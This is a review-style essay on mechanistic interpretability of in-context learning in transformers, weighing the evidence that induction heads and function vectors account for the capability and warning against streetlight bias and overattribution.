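# Streetlight bias in interpretability: are the known mechanisms credited with too much of in-context learning?

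## In-context learning and what it means to explain it

In-context learning happens when a language model uses its prompt to do a task, or to predict text better, without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, have found several mechanisms involved in it. They disagree about whether the best-understood mechanisms are credited with too much of the capability. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what the capability is and what would count as explaining it.

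Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave language models lists of sentences followed by invented labels. A prompt in their format, with new sentences, looks like this:

```
The room smelled of damp and the lift was broken -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
My parcel arrived crushed and two weeks late -> bar
The children adored the puppet show -> foo
I want my money back ->
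```

The right answer is "bar". To produce it, a model has to detect that every line ends in one of two words, find the property of the sentences that goes with each word, and check the last sentence for that property. Nothing in training tied "foo" to pleasant sentences, so the pairing has to come from the prompt. But the complaints in these four lines are also the longer sentences, so a rule about length would fit all four lines and give "foo" for the last sentence. If a model prefers the rule about complaints, that preference comes from training.

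*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives a second prompt, which pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. The model has to supply "Cairo" from its training, and the examples only narrow down which fact about Egypt to give. Task recognition means using the examples to identify a task the model learned in training. Task learning means using the examples to learn an input-label mapping that the model did not learn in training, and the "foo" and "bar" prompt requires at least some task learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the model GPT-3 and the term in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They chose the term to stay neutral on whether a model learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises old ones.

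### The parts of a transformer

All the models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at each token is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

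hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where h is the residual stream at the last token, m is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and each a is the output of one attention head. After the last layer the model converts h into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. At the current token, a head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every token it can attend to. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, which determine how much it attends to each token. It then copies information from those tokens by adding a weighted mix of their value vectors to the current token's residual stream. An MLP layer works on each token separately. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads in all. The largest Llama 2 model, with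 70 billion parameters, has 5,120 heads.

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) observed this addition directly. They asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and converted the residual stream into a next-token prediction at every layer. At layer 18 the leading candidate was "Poland". The MLP at layer 19 then added its output, and the leading candidate became "Warsaw". When they inserted that output into an unrelated run in which the stream represented "China", it made "Beijing" a stronger candidate.

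The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so researchers can also remove them individually. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or its average value to see what changes. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see what information it carries. Most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from these two operations.

### Two measures of in-context learning

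Brown and colleagues measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new query correctly after worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no examples, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Most of that 71.2% therefore did not depend on the examples, and an explanation of what the examples do has to account for about seven points on this test. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy with examples rose faster with model size than accuracy without them.

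The other measure needs no tasks. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that loss falls as a power law along a 1,024-token context: the more text a model has before it, the better it predicts what follows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, boiled this down to one number by comparing two positions. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later named it the token-loss difference and flipped its sign so that higher means better:

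token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L₅₀ is the average loss at the 50th token and L₅₀₀ the average loss at the 500th. Olsson and colleagues admit that they picked the positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token a text has usually settled its language and type, and the 500th lies near the end of the 512-token passages they used. Other positions gave them the same picture.

The difference was about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) in nearly all their trained models, from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. This means the typical probability on the right token was about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Oddly, large models are about the same as small ones by this measure, although they are far better in-context learners by few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to large models gaining most of their advantage within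 the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins.

Both measures are called in-context learning, but they capture different things. When a novel keeps repeating a character's surname, the loss at token 500 falls even though the model has been given no task. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure because it is more general and does not depend on a selection of tasks, but they conceded that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures are sensitive to the removal of different heads. A claim that some mechanism "drives in-context learning" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

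Few-shot tasks can be extractive or abstractive. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. For example, given "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", a prompt from Şahin and colleagues, the model should copy "pen". In an abstractive task, such as the one about capitals, the answer is not in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues found that they could remove some MLP layers with comparatively little harm to extractive tasks, while abstractive tasks depended on those layers. An account based only on attention heads that copy may therefore explain much about extractive tasks but little about abstractive ones.

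Some tasks don't fit neatly into either the extractive or the abstractive category. The "foo" and "bar" prompt is technically extractive, since both labels appear in it, but copying the right one requires understanding a sentence. Şahin and colleagues noticed that some nominally abstractive tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it.

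### Streetlight bias and overattribution

Streetlight bias is the tendency to look for, and find, explanations where the tools and prior results make looking easy. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, though he lost them in the park, because the light is better there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists "streetlight interpretability" among the faults of research on circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour). Researchers deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so their successes give a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain how a model does an arbitrary task.

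The choice of model can work the same way. Merullo and colleagues decoded the residual streams of models with up to 176 billion parameters, but concentrated their interventions on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million, because finding the right place to intervene took manual analysis. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in their small models, because the compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than model size. The choice of tools also narrows the search. Todd and colleagues looked for their function vectors only among attention heads, which is reasonable because heads move information between tokens.

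Overattribution means crediting a mechanism with more of a capability than the evidence shows it accounts for. It is a fault in the conclusion, whereas streetlight bias is a fault in the search. Either can occur alone, since someone may study the easiest task available and claim nothing beyond it. The worry is that streetlight bias can lead to overattribution. Olsson and colleagues said openly that a main reason to care whether induction heads (heads that continue a repeated pattern) drive in-context learning is that "we can understand them". That is a good reason to study induction heads, but it isn't evidence of how much of in-context learning they account for.

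### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim one can make for a mechanism is that it exists. A head that reliably continues repeated strings of random tokens exists, whatever else it does. So does a pattern of activations from which a separate classifier, called a probe, can read off the task. Neither fact shows that the model uses the thing for the capability in question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that task information in a model's hidden states does not reveal which parts of the intended concept its behaviour recovers, or whether the examples pin down one concept at all. (The prompt about complaints and long sentences did not.)

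To show that a mechanism contributes, a researcher has to change it and see the output change. Merullo and colleagues did this with the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". In contexts with no hint about capitals, the vector made the right city the model's top answer 21.3% of the time. This is clear evidence that the vector has an effect, but other mechanisms could still contribute a lot.

Necessity is a stronger claim, and it can mean two things. A trained model may need a mechanism to perform, so that performance collapses without it. Or the model may have needed the mechanism during training to acquire the capability, but have little use for it afterwards. Removing a head from a trained model tests only the first claim, because testing the second requires changing the training.

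The strongest claim is that a mechanism accounts for most of the capability. There are at least two ways to measure the mechanism's share. Let P be the intact model's accuracy and P₀ its accuracy without help from the examples. The first way is to remove the mechanism, measure the resulting accuracy P₋, and compute (P − P₋)/(P − P₀). The second is to disable everything else that might help, measure the resulting accuracy P₊, and compute (P₊ − P₀)/(P − P₀).

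A component's share of the benefit can be 100% when measured by removing it and 0% when measured by leaving it to work alone, or the reverse. Suppose one component identifies the task, another recalls the answer, and the model needs both. Removing either one destroys the whole benefit, but neither provides any benefit alone. Now suppose that two components do the same job and either would suffice. Removing one changes nothing, and either alone provides the whole benefit. The second case is also a practical problem, because circuit researchers have run into "backup" components that interfere with such tests. A component can therefore be necessary without being the only necessary one, and it may contribute to the benefit even if removing it does no harm.

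Olsson and colleagues separately rated their evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and that they account for the majority of it. For small models without MLP layers, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For large models, they rated the evidence for the majority claim as medium and correlational.

Their grading by model size introduces the question of scope, which matters for claims of any strength. Gao and Gao limit their main account to sentences with two classes of label, up to twelve examples and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and they exclude instructions and long-form tasks. Todd and colleagues tested more than 40 tasks, which they call relatively simple, and focused on prompts that the model already answered correctly. A mechanism might explain most in-context learning within such limits but little outside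 them. Model size alone can reverse a conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt found that two kinds of head were about equally important in a model with 70 million parameters but far from equal in larger ones.

### The candidates and the kinds of evidence

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. A function vector is built from the outputs of certain attention heads and makes a model perform a task when added to its activations. On the task-recognition view, the examples mainly select something the model learned in training. In a Bayesian version of this view, the examples are evidence that shifts probability among possible tasks. On the gradient-descent view, the model's ordinary computation does something like training on the examples while the weights stay fixed. On the retrieval view, the model answers by finding the stored example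 or label that matches the query and copying it.

Recent papers differ on which of these they emphasise. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a survey, calls learned optimisation resembling gradient descent the most prominent theory and also lists Bayesian inference and induction heads. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), in its summary of earlier work, links induction heads to the emergence of in-context learning during training and function vector heads to few-shot performance.

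Some of the proposed explanations are compatible because they describe different kinds of things. An induction head is a component, gradient descent is an algorithm, and task recognition describes what a model gets from its examples. All three could be right at once. Gao and Gao, for instance, argue for retrieval, but describe the heads that perform it as in effect induction heads that match on a sentence's class instead of a repeated token. Whether their result is evidence for or against induction heads depends partly on how broadly one defines the term.

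The evidence on in-context learning comes from several kinds of study. Some researchers follow a model through training and note which components appear when in-context learning does, which establishes timing but not cause. Patching shows what an activation can cause in a new setting. Ablation shows which components a trained model depends on. A few groups have changed the training to discourage or encourage copying, so they can test whether one ability has to develop before another. Changing the labels in the prompt separates recognising a task from learning it, but only in the model's behaviour, and doesn't locate a mechanism. Theory and experiments on very small models give exact results about systems that may or may not resemble large ones. Attempts to trace a whole circuit, from the examples to the answer, offer the most detail, but so far only on some of the narrowest tasks.

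## Watching models train and the case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues built the case for induction heads by studying models as they trained. They saved copies of 34 transformers at many points in training, compared the copies, and removed single heads more than 50,000 times. They concluded that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence for this preliminary and indirect. Their six arguments vary widely in strength, and all rely on a particular account of what the heads do.

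### How an induction head works

An induction head needs help from another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and later gets as far as "Mrs Durs". If the model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", it sees this:

```
position          1     2     3     4    ...   40    41    42
token             Mr    D     urs   ley  ...   Mrs   D     urs
token before it   -     Mr    D     urs  ...   and   Mrs   D
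```

The model is at position 42 and should predict "ley".

The bottom row comes from a previous-token head. At every position, this head attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the residual stream. Position 4 then contains information about both its own token, "ley", and the token before it, "urs". In a later layer, the induction head at position 42 forms a query from the token there, "urs", and compares it with keys that reflect the previous-token information in the bottom row. Position 4 matches best, so the head copies its token, "ley", into the residual stream at position 42. This raises the logit of "ley", the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

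The induction head has to attend to the position just after the earlier "urs". A head that matched "urs" with "urs" directly would attend to position 3 and copy the wrong token. A single layer can't make this shift, because a head compares only what is stored at two positions, and without an earlier head, position 4 has no record of what came before it. One-layer models therefore never form induction heads. (GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which the earlier head passes along the position of the previous "urs" and the induction head attends one place further on.) The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is more than a memorised table of common word pairs.

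To find such heads, researchers give a model n random tokens, r₁ to rₙ, followed by the same tokens again, r′₁ to r′ₙ. The prefix-matching score of a head is the average attention it pays, from each repeated token, to the token that followed the first copy:

score = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to n − 1

where a(x → y) is the share of the head's attention at x that goes to y. With 50 random tokens, as in *FlexModel* (2023), the right target is always 49 places back. A perfect head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues also require that a head copy, meaning that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They chose random tokens so that a head could not pass by guessing which words usually go together.

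*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that all eight small open models tested had induction heads by this measure. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, whereas a random head would score about 0.01. Models with a higher top score also tended to gain more from context, but the correlation was not significant (0.57, p = 0.14), and eight models are too few to establish whether the two are related.

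### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed the token-loss difference through training and found that it jumps in models with at least two layers. It starts below 0.15 nats, climbs to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changes. For the large models this window is perhaps 1–2% of training. In the small models the jump comes a little earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads form in the same window, and the training loss, which otherwise flattens smoothly, has a small bump there. One-layer models have no induction heads, no bump and not much in-context learning.

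The models' predictions also change as one would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better in this window at predicting the last token of "the Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and they now predicted it again. The mistake is arguably better evidence than the improvement, because many mechanisms could make a model better at predicting names but few would cause this error.

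This first argument would have failed if in-context learning had risen well before induction heads formed, or in models without them, because the heads could not then have caused the rise. But the timing doesn't show how much of the rise is due to them. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in the window, and Olsson and colleagues note that one might naively take this as the share due to induction heads. By the same reasoning, one could credit that share to anything else that formed in the window. The researchers' main worry was that models might learn at this point to make heads in different layers work together, which would produce induction heads and many other mechanisms at once.

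Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each large model, most from twice as far into training as the one before, and at that resolution two separate changes can look like one. A constant score after the window also doesn't show that the mechanism stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the model has to get the same 0.4 nats from harder and harder predictions, and it may use other mechanisms to do this. For these reasons, they thought their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the finished model.

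The coincidence across 34 models is weaker evidence than 34 independent coincidences would be. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that context size and batch size (how much text the model processes between updates to its weights) predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. How often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training text also matters. If so, models of different sizes with similar training settings should form induction heads at about the same time anyway.

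### Changing when the heads form

To get beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In what they call a smeared-key model, each head can blend the key at position j with the key one place earlier:

new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α for each head during training, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at "ley" is almost the same as the key of "urs". This shift normally requires a previous-token head, but here the key already includes it, so one layer is enough for an induction head.

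If induction heads drive the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper ones might go through it sooner. The one-layer smeared model did go through the jump, unlike an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way, and the two-layer smeared model went through it earlier than its control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, rightly emphasizes this experiment because it tests whether forming the circuit caused the capability to develop.

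The result also eases the worry about layers learning to work together, at least for the smallest models, because a one-layer model has no second layer and still learned to use its context. But smearing changes more than induction, because it gives every head access to the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tried it only on models with one and two layers. They took induction heads to be the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but thought that in larger models these heads may not explain all of it.

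Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened on the training data instead. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to some part of a model. Removing or adding a small fraction of the samples with the most influence on induction heads changed how the heads emerged, while removing or adding random samples had no effect. In-context learning changed along with the heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence of the link between the two. It is better evidence than timing alone, but the influential samples tended to be repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML, which might also teach a model to use its context in other ways. The data could then be a common cause of both changes.

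Şahin and colleagues tried a sharper test in models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, which was to stop the models from learning to copy and see what they learned anyway.

### Removing the heads and taking them apart

The third argument is ablation, which Olsson and colleagues consider the strongest where it applies. They ran each small model once and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads' attention fixed to the recording. From the start of the jump to the end of training, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models.

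The test is fairly clean in these models because, apart from some rescaling, the logits are a sum of one term per head and a term that depends only on the current token. Any benefit from earlier text therefore has to come through the heads. But holding attention at its recorded values preserves a previous-token head's main contribution, which is to direct the induction head's attention. The experiment therefore measures what induction heads output and provides little evidence about the importance of the heads that feed them.

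Strangely, removing most of the other heads *increased* the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the context, so damaging the model's general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. A worse model can therefore score higher on this measure of in-context learning, which is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of ability.

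MLP layers make the results harder to interpret. Removing a head can shift an MLP's inputs and break a computation that the head wasn't really part of. An MLP may also rely on two heads but still work with either one. The ablations had some unexplained exceptions. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect. In the six-layer model without MLPs, removing a head that was not an induction head appeared to undo the jump. Olsson and colleagues regarded the ablations as only suggestive for models with MLPs, and they had none for their large models. Later researchers, including Yin and Steinhardt, have removed induction heads from larger models.

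Olsson and colleagues' fifth argument is based on how the heads work. Some of them had previously worked out from the weights of a two-layer attention-only model how its induction heads operate. A head that finds earlier cases and copies what came next will help more as the text gets longer, because there are more cases to find. So if induction heads work as described, they must contribute something to in-context learning in a model of any size. This is a strong argument that they account for some in-context learning, but it doesn't show that they account for most of it. The researchers could claim a little more for the two-layer model, because the only other candidates they saw were simpler copying heads. One-layer models have those too, but don't show much in-context learning.

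### From small models to large ones

For large models, the case rests mostly on examples and resemblance. Olsson and colleagues identified three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the test for induction heads on random tokens and also do something else on meaningful text. One copies repeated passages word for word. Another, given a sentence in English, French and German, attends to the earlier word whose translation should come next, even when the word order differs.

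The third head works on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with roughly 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the four categories. The task is similar to the "foo" and "bar" prompt. Gao and Gao later traced heads that match on a sentence's class in this way.

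These examples show that a head can do both jobs, but not how often heads do or how much the rest of the model contributes. On a copying scale from −1 to 1, the translation head scores only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copier. The translation head does not always raise the logit of the right word directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. They rated this fourth argument as establishing only plausibility.

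The sixth argument is continuity between small and large models. Large models go through the same jump as small ones, with about the same amounts of in-context learning before and after, and they form induction heads too. Olsson and colleagues ask why, if another mechanism takes over in large models, their measurements show no visible sign of it. One possible answer is that the token-loss difference is nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to reveal a mechanism that only the larger one has. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that larger models have room for other circuits that combine heads across layers, and that above some size these circuits together might matter more than induction heads.

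Their summary table also gives the ratings between those already mentioned, which were strong and causal for both claims in small attention-only models, and medium and correlational for the majority claim in large ones. For small models with MLPs, the evidence that induction heads contribute something is still strong and causal, but the causal evidence for the majority claim is only medium. For large models, the evidence that they contribute something is medium, and is partly correlational and partly mechanistic.

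Each entry is the best grade given to any of the six arguments. For the majority claim in large models, the timing was graded "medium", the smeared keys "weak", the example heads "plausibility" and the continuity "analogy". Ablation and reverse engineering got no grade because neither covered large models. The "medium" therefore comes entirely from timing, which is poorly suited to showing a majority share, and "weak" would also have been defensible.

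### The fuzzy version of the hypothesis

Literal copying can't be most of what large models do with their prompts, and Olsson and colleagues never claimed that it was. For large models, they hypothesized a "fuzzy" kind of induction. A literal induction head predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the prompt. A fuzzy one predicts B after A if the prompt earlier contained A\* followed by B\*, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. If A\* and A are the same word in two languages, and B\* and B are too, this amounts to translating word by word. They said they could not yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do this in general.

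The fuzzy version is much harder to refute than the literal one, because "resembles" can mean almost anything. In the prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and ends with Egypt, Egypt resembles Greece and Cairo resembles Athens, so the right answer fits the pattern. But the model has to recall "Cairo" from its training, and calling all of this fuzzy induction would credit the head with the recall as well. Nearly any use of an example fits the pattern if we can choose the kind of resemblance after seeing the answer. A proper test would have to specify beforehand which similarity a head responds to, and then check that its attention follows only that similarity.

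One part of the hypothesis is easier to test. Olsson and colleagues expect the *same* heads that copy random tokens to do the fuzzy matching. If so, removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores should do a lot of damage to every kind of in-context learning. But their hypothesis also allows for circuits with a "similar mechanism", and if these include heads that score badly on random tokens, removing only the high-scoring heads would no longer be a good test. Such heads may exist. In a discussion under Variengien's (2023) *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher reports finding heads in the smallest GPT-2 that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. Nobody in the discussion could say whether these heads do a fuzzy kind of induction or something else, so they are not yet evidence for or against the hypothesis.

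*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also points out that in translation, words often have different numbers of tokens in each language. The French for "potatoes" might take four tokens and the English two, and it is unclear how a head that works token by token would translate between them.

Even where fuzzy matching clearly happens, the induction head may deserve only part of the credit. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a head may do the same simple lookup whether or not the text is meaningful, but work with richer information from earlier layers when it is. If so, in the example with months and animals, earlier layers would recognise that April and July are both months, and the induction head would only find the matching line. Whether induction heads then explain the behaviour depends on which step one finds hard to explain.

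### Two definitions of an induction head

Variengien, writing after six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, objects that "induction head" has two definitions. The first is mechanistic and refers to the circuit of a previous-token head and a matching head that researchers worked out in two-layer attention-only models. Under the second, behavioural definition, a head counts if it attends and copies in the right way on repeated random tokens, by whatever mechanism. Olsson and colleagues openly adopted the behavioural definition because analysing the weights of large models with MLPs was too complicated. They checked that the behavioural scores agree with the weights, but only in small attention-only models.

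It is misleading to use evidence for one definition of induction heads to support a claim about the other. Variengien says a typical introduction presents induction heads as the two-head circuit, then adds that they may account for most in-context learning. But the circuit is known from tiny models, while the evidence that induction heads matter in large models is about heads that pass a behavioural test. This presentation leads readers to believe that researchers know how induction heads work in large models. Variengien doesn't accuse the original papers of claiming this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites him when it describes the evidence from large models as "primarily behavioral".

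The simple mechanism is incomplete even in a two-layer model. Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a two-layer attention-only model on tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. Restoring only the connections that the textbook mechanism requires, with unrelated text everywhere else, recovered 35% of the lost performance. When the researchers tested each part alone, the textbook account was nearly right about what the heads copy (90% recovered), less so about the keys (79%), and poor on the queries (51%).

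The same researchers recovered between 86% and 91% with more elaborate versions, in which the heads match on several recent tokens and draw on more of the first layer. This partly supports the original idea, because the heads were still doing induction, though in a more complicated way than the standard diagram shows. Olsson and colleagues had already reported heads that match on several preceding tokens. But the result doesn't support applying the standard diagram to a model with 40 layers.

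Variengien also argues that random tokens are a narrow test. They remove every regularity of natural text except repetition, so a head that normally does something more complicated may use induction because nothing else is useful. He mentions a circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Four of its heads are in the top 10% on both matching and copying, but only two of them supply the answer. The other two influence those heads through intermediate heads.

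Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found similar variety among induction heads in a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. They also mixed three versions of the phrase, each with the same words in a different scrambled order, and one head came to attend mainly to earlier copies of the current version. A head can do this only if the vectors it receives already distinguish the three versions, so its attention must depend partly on computation in earlier layers.

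## Moving activations between prompts and the case for function vectors

Copying can't explain abstractive tasks, such as answering "young" after "hot: cold, big: small, old:". In 2023, two groups looked for activations that encode the relation between the words in each pair. They took activations from prompts with examples and inserted them into prompts without any.

### How to make a function vector

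Todd and colleagues first averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, and added this average to the residual stream of a new prompt with no examples. Adding it at layer 12 made the model produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. But the residual stream holds much besides the task, so they then looked for the individual attention heads that supply the task information.

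For one head, the method starts by running the model on intact antonym prompts and averaging the head's output at the last token. Call this average ā. The model then gets a prompt with shuffled labels:

```
intact      hot: cold    big: small    up: down     old:
shuffled    hot: down    big: cold     up: small    old:
```

The shuffled prompt has no consistent relation between words and labels, so "young" becomes less likely. During this run, the researchers replace the output of the one head with ā and leave the other heads alone. The head's FV score on the prompt is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

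FV score = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output, y is the right answer, and f(…)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives "young" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt, and 0.16 once the head's output has been replaced. The head then scores 0.06.

Todd and colleagues averaged this score over many prompts and tasks, did the same for all 448 heads, and kept the best ten. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts:

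v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

The ten heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ, so each task has its own vector. Finally, the researchers add v to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, at the last token of a prompt such as "fast:". If the vector works, the model answers "slow". For the largest Llama 2 model, they sum the outputs of 100 heads instead of ten.

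The score reflects only the information that shuffling destroys. A shuffled antonym prompt still shows the format and the kind of word to expect, so carrying that information doesn't raise a head's score. Because the score tests each head alone, it can also miss heads that help only in combination. A high score is therefore good evidence that a head carries the relation between inputs and labels, but a head with a low score may still be useful.

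### The results of 2023

On average over six tasks, adding the function vector had large effects in all three of these models:

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

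These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten examples, so accuracy with intact examples is 100% by construction. (Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include the other queries.) Without the examples, the vector provides (57.5 − 5.5)/(100 − 5.5), or 55%, of their benefit for GPT-J and 82% for Llama 2.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. With no examples, GPT-J's vector for capitals gave 83% accuracy, its antonym vector 48% and its past-tense vector only 20%. On 34 further tasks the average was 46%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never gave an antonym of x without the antonym vector, but did so 68% of the time with it.

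A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues decoded the capitals vector directly into words, they got capitals such as Moscow and Bangkok. But when they built a new antonym vector to match the original's 100 most strongly decoded words, it was 5% accurate, compared with 48% for the original. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers. These results suggest that a vector triggers computation in the layers that follow, as the researchers describe it.

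Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, skipped the search for heads and used the whole residual stream at one token. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer should be "Yellow". They wanted a vector that did not depend on "Corn", so they gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after L layers. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the residual stream at its arrow with the saved one. They summarise the idea as

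T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

where T is the model, S the examples and x the query. The early layers compress the examples into a task vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query.

Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the same prompts without the vector reached only 10–20%. But a saved residual stream includes everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written there, so the procedure's success doesn't show which components supplied the task information.

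Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector contradicts the examples. They gave LLMs examples of one task and, with those examples still in the prompt, overwrote the residual stream with the vector for another task. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. With past-tense examples and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Although the test covered only three pairs of tasks, it is the best evidence in either paper about how the models normally work, because the later layers could still attend to the examples and mostly didn't use them.

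### What a successful transplant shows

A successful transplant shows that a vector is enough to trigger a task in a model that can already do the rest, such as recalling the capital. The vector's 83% on capitals is therefore a share of what the *examples* contribute, and most of the mechanism that produces the answer is elsewhere in the model.

It is harder to infer what the model does when it has examples and nobody intervenes. Todd and colleagues did some arithmetic with vectors that illustrates the problem. They took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the vector for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should make the model name the capital of the last item, and GPT-J did so 60% of the time. With ten real examples of this task it managed only 32%, and with the vector extracted from such examples, 15%.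 A constructed vector that beats the examples can't be a record of what the model did with them. Transplants measure what a model can do when pushed, which may be more than it does unaided. (It may also be less. For translating the last item into French, the constructed vector scored 6% and the examples 45%.)

These experiments also don't show whether a vector can hold a rule that the model has just learned. Antonyms, capitals and plurals are all very common in training data, so a vector may only need to indicate which known relation to apply. If so, the 2023 results are evidence for task recognition but provide little evidence about task learning.

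Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, came closer to testing a new rule. They gave models sums that were all off by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and asked for 3+3. Given 16 examples, Gemma 2 (9B) gave the answer that followed the pattern 86% of the time. They traced this to a group of six heads that read the labels of earlier examples. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition every time.

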